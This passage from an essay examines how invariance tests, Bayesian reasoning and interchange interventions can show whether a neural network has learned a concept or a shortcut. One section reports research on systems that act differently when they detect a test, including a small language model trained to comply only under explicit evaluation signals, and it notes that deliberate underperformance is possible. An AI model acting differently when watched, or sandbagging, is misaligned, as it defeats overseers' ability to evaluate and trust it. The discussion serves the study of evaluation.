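But what counts as simple depends on the language. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) discusses several attempts to exclude grue, including the objection that its definition refers to a time. Goodman's answer was that someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would need to mention a time to define "green". A neural network's design and training play the role of the language, so a feature that is simple for the network may not be simple for a person.

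Shortcuts can be simple too. Lopez-Paz describes a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by whether the background is green or beige, and memorises the few training pictures that don't fit. This rule is probably simpler than any description of a cow. So although simplicity is a good argument against arbitrary rules, it does little to rule out shortcuts. Ruling them out requires varied tests, such as showing the classifier a cow on a beach.

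Some evidence suggests that acquiring a symmetry can mark real learning. Freeborn trained a small network to add whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. The network trained on 60% of the possible pairs and soon got nearly all of those right, but it did badly on the rest for a long time before its accuracy on them rose sharply to nearly perfect. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) divides training on such tasks into three stages. The network first memorises the examples, then acquires the task's symmetry, and then organises its internal features geometrically. One of the paper's symmetry measures checks whether a + b and b + a get the same answer. In these tasks, passing that check suggests that the network has moved beyond memorising, but it doesn't show which rule the network has learned, because a network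 that had learned multiplication would pass too.

### How a system can pass without the concept

A system can pass an invariance test by always giving the same answer, and matched controls will expose this. It can also pass because its designers built the symmetry in, or because it trained on the same transformations that the tester uses.

Building in a symmetry doesn't require access to the network's internals. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) describes how to average any model's scores over transformed inputs, much as KataGo does with rotated boards. The averaged scores are the same for every version of an input but can differ between possible answers, so the system can still choose an answer, right or wrong.

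Sevincel (2026), in *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner*, shows how little such consistency can guarantee. The planner has to move a small ball through a space full of obstacles without touching them. It describes every position relative to the start and the goal, which removes all the effects of moving the scene and most of the effects of turning it. The one remaining symmetry is rotation about the line from start to goal. If f is the planner's output and Af is its average over these rotations, the remaining asymmetry is

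r = ‖f − Af‖ / ‖Af‖.

For this planner r was 0.017, so it was almost perfectly equivariant, yet 48.9% of its paths hit something. The reason is that its error has two parts. If f\* is the correct output, then

‖f − f\*‖² = ‖Af − f\*‖² + r²‖Af‖².

A symmetry test can detect only the part of the error that changes with orientation, which here is less than 0.03% of the squared size of Af. It misses any error that the planner makes consistently in every orientation. Giving the planner the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle raised its success rate from 51% to 79%. Sevincel also reports that two planners with practically the same value of r had success rates 28 percentage points apart.

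Training on transformed inputs doesn't guarantee that a network will respond to them consistently, though Schlesinger and colleagues found that it usually makes networks more consistent. If a tester then uses the same transformations, a pass shows that the training worked for those transformations. To find out whether the network learned anything broader, the tester has to include kinds of change that were left out of training. KataGo, for example, still lost to larger rings after it had trained on smaller ones.

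Some people would say that it doesn't matter where an invariance came from if it holds widely enough, since human eyes and brains have built-in structure too and nobody counts that against people. Freeborn is sympathetic to this view and treats the steps before and after the network as part of the system if they are fixed in advance, run automatically and contribute to what the system can do. KataGo's averaging would qualify. But Freeborn also discusses a network that learned about planetary orbits with a lot of help from built-in structure, and considers it debatable whether the understanding belongs to the network or to the larger system. Schlesinger and colleagues point to recent work in which networks that learned a symmetry outperformed networks with it built in, using the same amount of compute, so neither learning a symmetry nor building it in is always better.

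The source of an invariance seems not to matter to someone who needs only that invariance. A planner that is guaranteed to treat north and south alike is useful however it came to do so. But the source does matter for predicting how the system will behave under other changes, because a guarantee about rotations covers only rotations.

### How much a result should change your mind

Suppose a system either has the concept or uses a shortcut, and a tester considers the two equally likely. The system passes a test that 95% of systems with the concept would pass, along with 60% of those using a shortcut. Bayes' rule gives

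P(concept | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61.

The pass has raised the probability that the system has the concept from 50% to only 61%. If the test instead pairs each item with a matched control, and 90% of systems with the concept pass but only 5% of those using a shortcut do, a pass raises the probability from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%, even though the paired test is harder for systems that have the concept.

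| Test | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 61% | 11% |
| With controls | 95% | 10% |

The test without controls is much more informative when the system fails than when it passes. If nearly every system that has the concept passes, a failure is strong evidence that the system lacks it, even though a pass provides little evidence that the system has it.

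These pass rates are invented. A real tester would have to estimate them, for example by building systems with known shortcuts and counting how many pass. Li and colleagues similarly damaged controllers to see which tests would detect the damage. The starting probability also matters. If the tester had initially thought there was only a 10% chance that the system had the concept, passing the paired test would raise it to 67%. When designers have built in the symmetry, every system passes with or without the concept, so passing doesn't change the probability.

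Repeating a weak test can provide strong evidence if the passes are independent. One pass on the first test multiplies the odds in favour of the concept by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. Ten independent passes would multiply them by 1.58¹⁰, or roughly 99, raising the probability from 50% to 99%.

But passes on similar tests are rarely independent. Suppose the ten tests are ten rotations, and the only shortcuts that pass any of them are those that ignore orientation, which pass all ten. If systems with the concept also pass or fail all ten together, the nine results after the first add no evidence, and the probability stays at 61%. Multiplying is justified only if passing one test doesn't make passing the next more likely among systems of the same kind.

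A different sort of test would add more evidence. Suppose the tester next changes the colours, and 95% of the remaining systems with the concept pass but only 20% of those using shortcuts do. Passing this one extra test raises the probability that a system has the concept from 61% to 88%.

### What a failure can mean

A failure may show that the system lacks the concept. The system may also have failed because the tester chose the wrong relation, the input was unfamiliar, the output varied by chance, or the system misapplied a concept it has.

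*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) draws a distinction that helps with the first two of these. The paper studies what happens when designers build a network with a symmetry that doesn't fit the task, but the distinction can also be used to sort test items. Its example is turning handwritten digits upside down.

| Kind of equivariance | Does the turned digit occur in normal use? | Does its label stay the same? | Example |
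|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Incorrect | Yes | No | 6, which becomes 9 |
| Extrinsic | No | Not defined by the data | 4 |

A transformation can be a fair test for one input but not for another. Chang and colleagues found this in their grid world, where a rotated move could be fine in one place but hit an obstacle in another.

On incorrect items, a system should break the relation, so one that always satisfies it must make mistakes. Wang and colleagues prove a minimum error rate for such systems. An invariant classifier can give only one label to each orbit, so it does best by choosing the most common label and getting the rest wrong. If all ten digits are equally common and every upside-down 6 looks like a 9, a classifier that always gives the same label after a half turn must misread at least a tenth of all digits.

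Extrinsic items are harder to judge. An upside-down 4 is still a 4 to a person, but a classifier trained on upright digits has never processed one. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) introduced the distinction and suggested that building in an extrinsic symmetry may help a network learn, while Wang and colleagues later showed that it can also do harm. How much a failure matters depends on where people will use the system. A classifier that fails on upside-down digits is fine for forms that always arrive the right way up, but not for parcels that land on a conveyor belt at any angle. In both cases, the failure shows that what the classifier has learned doesn't extend to that orientation.

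Chance is easier to check, by repeating the unchanged input.

A system can violate a symmetry even when it has learned the task well. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) includes an experiment in which a model is given eight numbers and answers a yes-or-no question about their median and spread. The correct answer doesn't depend on the order of the numbers. After 1,000 training examples, the model was 85.8% accurate, and its predictions for different orders differed from their average by 0.141 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 100,000 examples, it was 96.8% accurate and the difference was 0.024. A model with the symmetry built in was 99.5% accurate. The ordinary model had mostly learned to ignore the order, but its predictions still changed when the order did.

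Counting failures by orbit can make rare errors look serious. A player that errs at random on 2% of boards will get at least one board wrong in about 15% of orbits of eight boards.

Slips and missing concepts usually produce different patterns of failures. Random slips should be scattered and often disappear when the tester repeats the item or gives the system more time. If the system lacks a concept, its failures should share a description, such as "the group forms a ring", and it should also fail on new items that fit the description. More time may still fix some of these failures, as more search did for Go positions, so neither sign is decisive. The best check is to predict new failures from the description and test those predictions.

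### Understanding by degrees

If a system can have a concept and still make occasional mistakes, the tester needs a more flexible standard than pass or fail. Freeborn gives a graded account of understanding. On this account, if a system isn't merely memorising, its predictions about a property must be at least approximately invariant under changes that don't affect that property. The system understands more if it can cope with a wider range of changes and captures the underlying pattern more compactly.

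This fits the results in the earlier sections well, because nearly every system coped with some changes but not others. It also explains why a violation need not be a total failure. But the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and someone still has to choose which changes to test. Freeborn says this choice depends on what the tester is interested in.

Comparing invariances does not always show which of two systems understands more. Lopez-Paz suggests ordering invariances by whether one set of transformations contains another. If one puzzle solver copes with new colours and a second copes with both new colours and larger grids, the second ranks higher. If the first copes only with new colours and the second only with larger grids, neither set contains the other, so this ordering can't rank them. A tester could still rank them by how often each kind of change comes up in practice, but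 the ranking would then depend on what the systems are used for.

### When a system can tell that it is being tested

Goodman's emeralds change colour at a particular date. A system could also change its behaviour when something in the input suggests a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) works out the consequences for judging whether a language model really follows the norms its developers intended, but the argument applies to any hidden rule.

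The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tester sees the system's behaviour in only a limited set of situations.
- The system may respond to a signal that is correlated with being tested.
- There are two hypotheses about the system that predict the same behaviour in all the tested situations and different behaviour elsewhere.

No amount of data from the test can separate the two hypotheses. The probability of any recorded conversation is the product of the probabilities of the tester's questions and the system's replies, averaged over the possible signals. Every factor is the same under both hypotheses, so the conversation is equally probable under both, and no method of analysing the records can do better than guessing.

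The argument relies mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. The result is useful mainly because it shows how easily that assumption can be true. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent has to get past lava, and all 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails. An agent that always avoids the lava and one that avoids it only when guardrails are present behave identically in the test. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model that complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when the signal was only implicit.

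The theorem doesn't make behavioural tests useless, as Santos-Grueiro stresses. They can still find failures and show how a system behaves under the tested conditions. There is also a limit on how much the behaviour can change. If tests and normal use are equally common, and I is the information that the signal carries about which one is happening, then the distance V between the system's behaviour in the two settings satisfies

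V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions, and I is in nats (a bit is about 0.69 nats). If the signal carries 0.005 nats, the probability of any action can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the settings. A tester can therefore reduce the problem by making test items look like normal inputs.

Symmetry tests are particularly hard to disguise, because many transformed inputs look strange. An upside-down photograph or a puzzle made of punctuation marks strongly suggests that someone is running a test. The safest items are those whose original and transformed versions could both plausibly turn up in normal use. Unfamiliarity is also least likely to explain a failure on these items.

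What a pass shows depends on the concept being tested. A system can't easily fake an ability, because it needs some way to produce right answers across a varied test. It could still hide an ability by deliberately answering badly. With a norm such as honesty, a pass may show only that the system can identify the honest answer, and it might answer differently when nothing indicates a test.

### Swapping internal states between inputs

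If two rules produce the same behaviour in a test, looking inside the system may help distinguish them. One method is the interchange intervention, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues used in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The tester runs a network on one input, copies part of its internal state, and pastes it in while the network processes another input.

Suppose a tic-tac-toe network seems to store the location of X's threat in a particular group of neurons. The test could go like this:

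1. Run the network on the original board, where X holds 1 and 2 and O holds 5. It blocks at 3.
2. Run it on a second board, where X holds 7 and 8, O holds 5, and the threat is at 9. Record the activity of the chosen neurons.
3. Run it on the original board again, but replace the activity of those neurons with the recorded activity.

If the neurons store the threat's location, the network should now play at 9, even though nothing on the original board threatens that cell. This is an invariance test inside the network, and its matched control is to copy the activity from a board where X holds 1 and 2 but O holds 8. The threat is still at 3, so the move shouldn't change.

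Freeborn discusses a related experiment on Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves without seeing a board. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the board from the network's internal state, and it got about 2% of squares wrong. The probe's accuracy showed that the internal state contained information about the board, but not that the network used it. They then edited the internal state so that the probe would read a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, even when no legal game could produce it. This change is much stronger evidence that the network keeps track of the board than its legal moves alone would be.

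Such experiments also have limits. If the tester copies a whole layer, and the rest of the network depends only on that layer, the network will give its answer for the other board whatever the layer contains. The copied part therefore has to be small, and the tester should check that information about the rest of the original board survives. A network may also store the same information in two places, so that replacing one copy has no effect. Finally, a pasted state can create a combination that never occurs in normal use, so the result may be weak evidence of how the network usually works.

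The tester also has to choose which neurons to examine and how to interpret them. A tester with enough freedom to search will probably find some group of neurons that seems to fit almost any hypothesis, so they should fix both choices before trying them on new boards.

A successful swap does not identify the concept by itself. In the example, the neurons might store "the corner next to a pair of Xs" instead of "the cell where X threatens to win", and the policy would move at 9 in either case. The tester would need another board to tell them apart, such as one where X holds 7 and 9 and the threat is at 8.
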